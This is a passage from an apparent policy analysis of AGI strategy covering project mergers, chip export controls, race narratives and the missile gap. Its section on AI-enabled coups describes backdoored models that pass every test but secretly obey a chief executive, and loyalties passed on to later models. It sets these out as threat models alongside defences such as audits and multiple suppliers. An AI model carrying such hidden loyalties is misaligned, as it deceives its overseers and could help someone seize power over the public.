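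The department could also have stopped buying Claude and used another model. By blacklisting Anthropic, it made insisting on similar restrictions riskier for every other company. A single company's restrictions don't protect the public much, because the government can turn to a competitor. The same restrictions would work better as laws that applied to every supplier and to a national project. Under nationalisation, there would be no outside supplier to refuse, and the only objectors would be employees, whom the government could replace.

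### What would merging the projects change?

Several companies now compete at the frontier of American AI development. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would happen if these companies, and any others in the West, merged into one project. They expect merging to reduce racing between Western companies and to concentrate power, though they don't know by how much. They can't say whether it would increase or reduce racing with China or the risk of theft.

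| Effect of merging | Direction | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less | Whether regulation could have reduced it anyway |
| Racing with China | Could go either way | Whether the American lead grows, and how China reacts |
| Theft of model weights | Could go either way | Whether better defences outweigh more determined attacks |
| Concentration of power | More | How well the project's designers limit its power |

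Two companies that have merged can't race each other, but teams inside a single project may still compete for chips and promotion. Competition also has some benefits, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer models, if customers can tell the difference. A regulator might keep these benefits while reducing the racing, for example by requiring every developer to get approval before training a much more capable model.

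The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the merged project pools its members' chips, it should initially move faster and extend the American lead, which could make the race less frantic. But big government projects tend to be bureaucratic, and having fewer teams means fewer chances of a good idea.

Suppose pooling puts the project ten months ahead of where the best company would have been, but the project then advances 20 per cent more slowly than that company would have. It loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead disappears after 50 months. On these invented numbers, merging speeds up American AI if AGI is two years away and delays it if AGI is ten years away.

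China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, and Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan as one way to do so. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically embarrassing to announce a pause, even if its lead were long enough to allow one.

Having more AI projects gives spies more chances to steal model weights. If a spy has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent. Merging the companies reduces the danger as long as the single project's risk stays below 27 per cent. The merged project would probably have better defences, but foreign governments would try harder to steal from it and might start earlier. A very large project also has more employees and buildings to protect.

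Forethought argues that better defences should keep out most criminals and weaker states, however much they want the project's secrets, but that China has the skill to exploit any remaining weakness and would have the strongest reason to try. So merging projects is more likely to keep dangerous AI from spreading widely than to keep it from China.

Forethought's conclusion depends most on concentration of power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good AI to many people, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and leave everyone else much weaker. A monopoly would work more closely with the government, because a president has time to deal with one project but not ten. The monopoly would also have no domestic competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct.

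Forethought suggests ways to limit a single project. For example, the project could train and test the basic models and then be required to share them with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell the results. Legislators could also forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But these rules restrain a monopoly only as long as someone can enforce them, whereas in a competitive market, a company that stops selling to the public loses money to its competitors.

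Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. They stress that they could easily be wrong and that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

This judgement depends partly on their estimate that the danger from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who expects loss of control by default will care more about how many teams are attempting something dangerous. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, five projects would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one such loss. Projects that use the same methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so the added risk from having five would be smaller than this suggests. But that added risk is still the best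 reason to prefer one project, provided that it would be as careful as each of the five.

### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people accept the objections to merging but think it will happen anyway, so they think it makes sense to focus on making the single project a good one. Forethought isn't convinced that projects will merge. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, but more than one still might. If AGI earned $300 billion in total and cost each company $100 billion to train, three companies could split the revenue equally and all break even. American competition law also makes a complete private monopoly harder to achieve.

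One developer might still pull ahead of the rest once AI did most of the research. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to nearly its best models. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as computing power. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, no rival would have to be more than about a year behind. However, more companies would then hold weights that a foreign spy could steal.

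Governments will almost certainly want more influence over AI for national-security reasons, but they can get it through contracts and regulation. The United States buys its fighter aircraft from several private companies and still decides who may have them.

### Could AI help someone seize power?

In August 1991, Soviet officials including the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take over the country. They had tanks in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even established dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants.

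*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. The paper focuses on systems that are better than top human experts at things like developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A plotter could exploit them in several ways.

The simplest method is to make AI workers loyal to one person. A president might order the armed forces to replace soldiers with drones that obey the commander-in-chief without question. The president could do this openly, presenting it as an ordinary improvement in discipline. If the president later gave an illegal order, there might be few people left who could refuse it.

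The head of an AI company could try to gain military power secretly. A few trusted engineers, or the company's own AI, could train a model that behaves normally in every test but obeys the chief executive at a critical moment. If the armed forces put that model into their weapons, the chief executive could take control of those weapons. The model might also pass its loyalty on to later models if the company used it to help train them.

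A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. Its members would have the equivalent of thousands of brilliant strategists and hackers, while their opponents had only human advisers or older models. They could use this advantage to gain influence gradually until they were strong enough to stage a coup. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

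Neither private nor public ownership removes the danger. A national project puts the AI and the army under the same person, who can give orders openly. Private ownership separates control of the two, but it gives the owner the first chance to tamper with the models. A company head and a president who worked together would have both advantages, which is a reason to be wary of very close partnerships between companies and governments.

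Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and give several groups access to their best systems. Legislators and courts could then use AI as good as the president's to examine the president's actions. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

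To illustrate the last of these measures, suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of being secretly disloyal. An army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance of total betrayal. If it divides its forces equally among three suppliers, and a coup needs two of them, the chance that enough suppliers are disloyal falls to 0.7 per cent. But the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14 per cent, so the army has to be able to withstand a betrayal by a third of its forces. The benefit would also largely disappear if all three suppliers had built on the same corrupted model, because their loyalties would no longer be independent.

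Checking models for secret loyalties is currently the weakest measure, because nobody can reliably prove that a model has none. Auditors can still examine who changed the training data and who had permission to change it, so a plot would at least require more people.

Rules that a model enforces itself could face the same objection as Anthropic's restrictions, since a military AI that refuses some orders might look like a supply chain risk. A narrow rule, such as one against helping a president ignore an election result, should be easier for a government to accept, because the Defense Department asked for all lawful uses and that use isn't lawful. If Congress wrote the rule and independent inspectors checked that every supplier's models followed it, neither a chief executive nor a president could decide alone what the AI refused to do.

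## Which policies depend on the vision, and which do not?

Governments have to make AI policy before anyone knows which strategic vision is right, so policies that suit several visions are especially useful. Delaney and colleagues found that better cybersecurity at AI developers suits almost every vision, while a larger American lead over China is less useful to people who want a balance of power.

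The table below compares nine policies across the five families of visions. Where a cell names someone, the judgement is theirs. The other cells are inferences from what each family relies on for safety. "Chip-based verification" means using features of chips, or devices attached to them, to check where the chips are and what they are doing.

| Policy | Winning the race | Mutual deterrence | Joint development | Halt | Distributed control |
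|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cybersecurity | For. Aschenbrenner fears that China will steal the algorithms | Up to a point. Barnett and Scher say rivals must still be able to see and disrupt projects | For. Members might steal from one another | For. A thief could train a stolen model further | For. Buterin wants stronger defences against hacking |
| Chip export controls | Mostly for. Amodei says American chips would help China | Weaker case. Delaney and colleagues think a larger lead is worth less here | Depends on whether China is a member | Disputed. alesziegler says they sour relations and hinder a pause | Mostly against. They decide who may have compute |
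| Government testing before release | For, if it is quick | For. It shows when a model nears a red line | For. Partners need common tests | Too late. The dangerous model would already exist | Mixed. It can catch dangerous skills, but officials may favour some developers |
| Disclosure rules | For, if only the government sees the reports | For. Rivals make fewer wrong guesses | For. Partners need to know about each other's work | For. Inspectors learn where to look | For. Narayanan and Kapoor want better incident reporting |
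| Chip-based verification | For. It helps to catch smugglers | For. Delaney thinks a lasting stand-off needs good verification | For. Members have to find secret projects | Essential. MIRI's draft would monitor all but small groups of chips | Mixed. Whoever checks the chips may be able to switch them off |
| Limits on open weights | For. China could download the best models | For dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep them from terrorists | For. Copies would escape the common rules | For. Nobody can recall a published model | Mostly against. Narayanan and Kapoor fear dependence on a few companies |
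| Power to stop a training run | Mixed. It helps after an accident but could cost the lead | For. A government could stop a project before a rival attacks it | For. Someone has to enforce the rules | Essential. Barnett and Scher make it part of their Off Switch | For emergencies. Buterin would involve three international bodies |
| State investment in compute | For. More compute extends the lead | Mixed. It helps a follower keep up and a leader pull away | For, if members share the compute | Against. Inspectors would have more chips to monitor | For, if many countries invest |
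| Incident channel with China | For. It makes an accidental war less likely | For. It helps governments tell an accident from an attack | For. It is a cheap first step | For, though it stops nothing | For, ideally with other countries included |

Only the incident channel and disclosure rules have support in every column. The channel costs little and doesn't change who is ahead. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends setting one up before a crisis and learning from arrangements such as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. But a channel may close just when tension is highest. China called off the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

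People can also agree on a policy's name, such as disclosure rules, and disagree about its content. Frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, and IAPS has proposed a common standard for reporting the risks of that internal use. People who want to win the race and supporters of mutual deterrence could both support the standard. But those who want to win would keep the reports secret from China, while supporters of deterrence would want China to read some of them.

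### How much security is enough?

All five families are compatible with keeping criminals and terrorists out of AI companies, but they differ on keeping out foreign governments, because mutual deterrence only works if rivals can see and damage a project. If American security became good enough to stop Chinese spies and hackers, China might have to choose between accepting American dominance and bombing a data centre.

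Very tight security can also hide abuse inside a company. If only twenty people may work with the company's best model, it is less likely to leak, but there are also fewer people who could notice that the chief executive has given it a secret loyalty. Someone who worries about concentration of power would therefore want outside inspectors to have access too.

Secrecy is also less useful if rivals can catch up without stealing anything. Sullivan and Feldman consider a world where AI falls short of superintelligence, breakthroughs are easy to copy and China is racing. They think the United States might then do better to publish or widely license safe versions of important systems, so that the world runs on American AI instead of Chinese. Even then, a developer would have to protect its customers' data and stop intruders from tampering with its models.

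### The present chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could often rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this loophole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February to get a licence.

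The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would need about two years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, so the rule permits small-scale use but not frontier training. The limit applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company might get round it by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Training one large model across those sites would be awkward, but they would work well for answering customers' questions.

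The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, used to advise that they didn't cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### What happened to the H200?

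The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it can still train advanced models. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions BIS set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, where the government charged a 25 per cent tariff.

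Officials seem to have concluded that complete bans were pushing Chinese firms to improve their own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Selling an older chip might slow that effort while the newest ones stayed out of reach.

But the plan could work only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy the chips. In March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that both governments had given their approval and that production was restarting, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) cites a source who said that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly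 allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that China wanted to support its own chip industry and reportedly feared that the chips had picked up hidden vulnerabilities while passing through the United States.

Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If these were all H200s sold at $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, about a tenth of what the ten companies were allowed to buy. In mid-November Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

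### Chip controls under each vision

For people who want to win the race, this episode is evidence against Huang's argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology. The argument only works if China accepts that dependence, and on these terms it mostly refused. Amodei's case for a ban looks somewhat better, because Chinese companies clearly want more compute. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. But the same article reports that researchers found patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The bans may also be part of the reason Beijing wants independence.

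A supporter of mutual deterrence would judge the controls on China by how far behind they leave it. While the gap is six or seven months, Beijing can hope to catch up. If the controls widened it to two years, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to sabotage American projects. The same person might still favour the controls on Iran and North Korea, which the November rule also covers, because fewer governments would then have dangerous AI that terrorists could steal.

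Under joint development, the case for chip controls depends on who joins. Forethought's proposed group of democracies would ban frontier training by outsiders, and chip controls are the most practical way to enforce that against China. But the November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whose cooperation such a group would want. If China is meant to join, the controls are either an obstacle or something to trade away. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the rule came out, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The most obvious ones are limits on the minerals that American manufacturers buy from China.

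A halt is easier to verify if China has fewer chips. With today's training methods, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could do 10^27 calculations, the amount assumed earlier for a dangerous system, in about seven weeks. But inspectors would know who had bought those chips. If a ban leads China to make as many itself, nobody outside the country will have a list of where they went. Someone who wants a halt might therefore prefer to sell China chips that inspectors can track rather than ban sales, even apart from alesziegler's worry about sour relations.

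The export controls fit worst with the vision of distributed control. American companies that report their shipments don't need licences for the five added countries, so a data centre in Brazil can get chips more easily if its owner is American. The controls also slow the Chinese developers who publish most of the best open models. Buterin's emergency limit on compute would be much stricter, but it would apply to everyone equally.

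### Choosing when the facts are uncertain

Suppose a policy that protects the American lead is worth 10 if the lead lasts and −5 if it doesn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If *p* is the probability that the lead lasts, the policy's expected value is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5, so it is worth adopting only if *p* is above one third. Someone who thinks the lead has a 40 per cent chance of lasting should support the policy, and someone who thinks it has a 25 per cent chance should oppose it. Evidence about how fast China copies American models could settle their disagreement.

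It wouldn't settle every disagreement. A supporter of mutual deterrence might think a lasting lead would cause a war, and so value the policy at −10 if the lead lasts and −1 if it doesn't. That person should oppose the policy however likely the lead is to last. Two people should therefore check whether they both want the lead to last before they argue about how long it will.

A government may also be able to wait. Suppose it will know in a year whether the lead will last, but the policy will be worth only 7 by then. Waiting is worth 7*p*, because the government will adopt the policy only if the lead lasts. Acting now is better if 15*p* − 5 is more than 7*p*, which means *p* must be above 62.5 per cent.

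The answer changes if the government can cancel the policy after a year, because the loss from a mistake falls from 5 to 1. Acting now is then worth 11*p* − 1.

| | Adopt it if the choice is now or never | Adopt it now if waiting a year is possible |
|---|---|---|
| The government can't undo the policy | *p* above 33% | *p* above 62.5% |
| The government can cancel it after a year | *p* above 9% | *p* above 25% |

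So someone who thinks the lead has a 40 per cent chance of lasting should act now if the policy is easy to cancel and wait if it isn't. Finding out sooner whether the lead will last would also be valuable. At 40 per cent, acting now on the policy that can't be undone has an expected value of 1, compared with 4 for a government that already knew the answer and would act only if the lead was going to last. Testing and disclosure rules help governments find out, which is one reason they suit so many visions.

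Waiting is also risky, because the year might not bring an answer. CFG warns that a government that waits for clarity may lose its chance to act at all. Europe can't quickly build data centres or train inspectors once it discovers that it needs them.

### Which policies are hard to reverse?

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible decision. Investment in compute is partly reversible, since a government can turn off a data centre, but its owners, workers and local politicians will resist. A country that has spent heavily on data centres will therefore find it harder to switch to halting AI development. Merging the leading AI companies would also be hard to reverse, especially if the merged project became more powerful than the officials who wanted to break it up.

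Chip controls are easy to change on paper. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the system, and the November rule formally removed most of it, as Morrison Foerster explains. The effects of controls can last much longer than the rules themselves. When Washington reopened the H200 trade, it couldn't restore Beijing's trust in the supply or undo what Chinese engineers had learned while the trade was closed. Sales are hard to reverse too, because a chip in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years after Washington changes its policy.

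A government can keep more visions possible by preparing what several of them need, such as a register of advanced chips, trained inspectors and legal power to stop a training run. If it never uses them, it loses only what they cost. But a president could use the power to stop training runs to punish a company that had criticised him, so that power, like licensing, would need clear legal grounds and court review.

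### Two searches for robust policies

Sullivan and Feldman look for good policies by asking three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will progress be uneven and hit limits for some time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate what others invent? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | China racing? | What they suggest for the United States |
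|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and tighten chip controls as far as it can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the frontier, go slowly enough to be safe and share access with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Strengthen its defences and use chip controls at most to buy time |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to improve defences, or to block others |
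| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep the controls and spread American systems early |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems fast, perhaps as open models, since controls may backfire |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete on deployment, mostly with open models |

One proposed approach is to choose the most likely world as a base case, test each policy against it, and then protect the country in the worst worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. Governments should also know which policies they could reverse, and intelligence agencies should watch for signs that a different world is emerging.

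This protection against other worlds is the most important part of the method, because even the most likely of the eight worlds may not be very likely. Suppose superintelligence and easy copying each have a 60 per cent chance, a racing China has a 70 per cent chance, and the three are independent. World 3 is then the most likely, at about 25 per cent, so a government that planned only for World 3 would have about a 75 per cent chance of planning for the wrong world.

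The question about copying needs to be split into one about models and one about compute, because Chinese developers are some months behind in models but much further behind in compute. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that the reason copying is easy matters. If China has good chips of its own, they say, American chip controls become essentially useless, but if China is copying the models, controls can still slow the spread. Yet they put both cases in the same world in their grid.

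CFG starts from five scenarios instead of eight: AI progress slows, a few firms come to dominate, the United States and China have an arms race, an accident leads to diplomacy, or AI automates its own research. Its evaluators rated more than forty policy options on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also picked their ten favourites and said how confident they were in each option. CFG kept twenty, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious risks in a particular scenario.

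One of the twenty policies would unify Europe's capital markets so that its technology companies could raise money more easily. CFG considers this critical if a few firms dominate or there is an arms race, and still valuable, though less urgent, if progress slows. But it rates the policy's political tractability as low and its difficulty as high, so a policy can be useful across these scenarios and still fail because governments won't agree to it.

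CFG also says that governments shouldn't adopt only some of the options, because that might leave Europe with scattered capabilities that can't compete. This makes the package less robust than its parts. If each option had an independent 80 per cent chance of adoption, the chance of getting all twenty would be about 1 per cent, and the chance of getting all six of the most urgent would be only 26 per cent.

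The two searches produced many of the same policies, including more compute, more energy, stronger partnerships with allies and more work on safety. One reason may be that Sullivan and Feldman and CFG all want to strengthen their own side. Sullivan and Feldman want to extend American advantages over China, and CFG wants to strengthen Europe's position. Their policies may therefore work in many possible futures without appealing to people who want something else. For example, CFG's twenty options include a "CERN for AI" with enough compute to train frontier models, which anyone who wants a halt would want to stop.

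Better protection for hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure does well in both searches and suits all five families. So does most safety research, as long as it doesn't also make models much more capable. CFG also proposes that Europe develop verification equipment that it could offer to rivals as a neutral broker, but lists this as a long-term measure. Someone who wanted a halt soon would start with this equipment, because inspectors would need it to verify the halt.

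## Do these visions change how governments act?

When a government calls AI a race, that framing may have little influence on its policy. Suppose a president makes it easier to build data centres and says that the country has to beat China. Fear of China may have caused the decision. But the president may have wanted the data centres for the jobs, and cited competition with China to win votes in Congress. Or something else, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do, may have led to both the statement and the policy.

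| Role of the race talk | What officials do if they learn that the rival isn't racing | What their private records contain |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the policy | Drop the policy or shrink it | Worry about the rival before anyone proposes the policy |
| It justifies a policy they chose for other reasons | Keep the policy and find another argument for it | The policy first, then a search for arguments |
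| It merely accompanies the policy | Carry on as before, perhaps with the same slogan | Other reasons, and little about the rival |

These roles can overlap. A president who doesn't believe in the race may still need the argument to get a bill through Congress, and then it changes policy without changing the president's mind. Beijing also hears the argument, whether or not the president believes it.

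### How talk of a race could start one

Researchers worried about this before most politicians had heard of AGI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both the race narrative and an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

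In the self-fulfilling version of the argument, officials come to believe that whoever builds powerful AI first will dominate everyone else. They see a rival's data centres, which could be for superintelligence or for online shopping, and assume the worst. Because they think they are in a race, they spend more, test less and try to hold the rival back. The rival may have had no interest in racing, but it now faces a hostile country that is rushing to build something dangerous, so it speeds up too. The officials take this as proof that they were right.

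Someone can contribute to the process without thinking the race has begun. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defence, called for more investment in AI and said there might be an arms race, "but we're not yet in it" (quoted in CNAS, 2021).

A false alarm grows into a race only if each side reacts strongly enough to the other. Suppose the United States wrongly concludes that China has sped up, and spends an extra $10 billion on AI. If each country answers every extra dollar of its rival's spending with 50 cents, China adds $5 billion, the United States adds another $2.5 billion, and so on until their extra spending totals $20 billion. If each answers with $1.10, the spending keeps growing until one of them runs out of money or chips.

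### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads to America. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret spy flights that gave him reason to doubt these claims, but he couldn't publish them, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

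The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number seems to have been about four.

The American build-up continued after the government stopped believing in the gap. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the next month Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the missile programmes. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had other reasons, including a wish for weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and the air force had wanted far more missiles all along. So the gap seems to have been partly a cause of the build-up and partly a justification for it.

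The Soviet Union had four launchers when the United States feared hundreds, and the American lead gave the Soviets a reason to catch up. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, probably in part to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It might have built them anyway, but the two countries ended up in the arms race that the United States had imagined.

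People have been applying the Sputnik comparison to AI for years. The Intercept (2019) criticised an article that asked whether America was "ceding the future of AI to China" and whether another Sputnik moment was coming. The measurements behind such warnings were often poor. Chatham House (2023) found that some rankings of countries relied on skills LinkedIn users listed for themselves. In some rankings, a search engine with the latest language technology could also count the same as a city council running decades-old software.

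Today's tests of AI models are much better than that, and they put the United States ahead. American leaders know this, so they are unlikely to repeat Kennedy's mistake about who is ahead. They could more easily be wrong about what China is trying to do, which benchmarks and satellite photographs can't show.

### Isn't the competition real anyway?

A sceptic can reply that changing the vocabulary would make little difference. Companies would still compete for customers, chips and researchers, and armies would still want better weapons than their enemies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in their original paper that race rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership.

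Not all competition is a race. Japan and Germany have competed to sell cars for decades, and neither expects the other to win once and for all. People in a race do expect a final winner, which gives them a reason to take risks that would be foolish in an ordinary market. The danger therefore depends on whether officials think the first country to reach powerful AI takes everything. If they keep that belief, dropping the word "race" does not reduce the danger.

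The race to AGI may also be between companies rather than the countries named in speeches. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, and that the actual race is between companies based mainly in the United States. If so, rules that bound all of those companies would slow the race, and exempting them in order to beat China would speed it up.

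### What Washington and Beijing say

The White House called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. In September 2026, while the heads of AI companies were calling for restraint, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to.

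China's official language, by contrast, emphasises cooperation. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, and his government published its own plan for global AI governance. But one would also expect a country that is behind to ask for cooperation. If governments agreed to share technology and oppose monopolies, China would gain better access to American chips. China also wants to lead. Its national AI plan of 2017 aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

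The words governments use don't always predict what they do. The Trump administration has talked about winning throughout, but it has tightened chip controls at some times and loosened them at others. The Bennett School (2026) describes the administration's repeated reversals on trade restrictions, and Rendall and colleagues take the decision to allow sales of H200 chips as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing. Supporters and opponents of those sales both said their policy would help America win, so the language of winning can't explain the choice between selling the chips and banning them.

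Race talk might have a stronger effect on domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use it to make safety rules look like help for the enemy, and that it also reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But Cruz is a conservative who opposes much regulation unrelated to China, so the race looks more like a justification for his position than the cause of it.

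Joe Biden's administration is a better test. *The three main doctrines* quotes an Axios report from its last days, in January 2025, about officials who worried about misinformation and job losses. Axios reported that, in private, "every move, every risk was calculated" to stop China from getting there first. The officials said this to journalists, so it isn't quite the same as a private record, but it suggests that they sincerely held this belief and that it influenced policy. Even so, Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked it in his first week back in office and issued another, which says the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership", as Oldenburg and Papyshev note.

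Two administrations that both wanted to stay ahead of China treated domestic safety rules in opposite ways, so believing in a race doesn't seem to be enough to make a government deregulate. The belief probably had more influence on the chip controls, which target China directly and cost American companies a lot of money, so they are hard to explain as a favour to industry.

Talk of a race can attract money too. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about an AGI arms race help justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build American data centres. But Stargate's backers also expect a profit, and it would be hard to show how much less they would have invested if nobody had mentioned China.

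### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They point out that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to win such a race, and that there is nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it. Others work in an industry that benefits from it, and the paper compares them to earlier groups that had inside information and exaggerated foreign threats.

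Chinese policy documents concentrate on using AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers factories, hospitals and schools. Among its targets is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to transform the world within a few years would have less reason to care about such targets.

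China's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Beijing lets companies publish their best models, which a state hoping for a decisive advantage would presumably forbid. It also held up large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would have helped Chinese developers immediately. The delay makes more sense for a government that wants its own chip industry in ten years than for one that wants superintelligence in two.

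There is evidence on the other side. *The three main doctrines* cites reports that the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of AI investment and that, for security reasons, the Chinese government told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal. This is a company's goal, not the state's, but the state could adopt it quickly because it has more control over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones.

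Public silence about superintelligence is weak evidence that a government isn't racing to build it, because a government that was secretly racing would also keep quiet. Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent belief that China is racing, and thinks a racing government would avoid the subject 70 per cent of the time and any other government 95 per cent of the time. On these invented numbers, silence lowers their belief only to 24 per cent. Turning away useful chips is stronger evidence, because it means giving up something that would help in a race. If a racing government would be half as likely as any other to do it, the belief falls further, to about 14 per cent.

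Most likely, China's leaders want to be strong in AI, care most about adoption and self-sufficiency, and haven't committed to a race for superintelligence. They could change their minds, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. Signs of a shift toward racing would include Chinese companies no longer publishing their best models, officials moving top researchers into a closed state project, or Beijing suddenly buying every advanced chip it can get. Some of these could have other explanations. For example, a company might stop publishing models because it wants to charge for them.

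### What players did in 43 simulated races

Researchers can't rerun history without the talk of an AI race, so some use games instead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides what AI research to do, openly or in secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, often by rolling dice.

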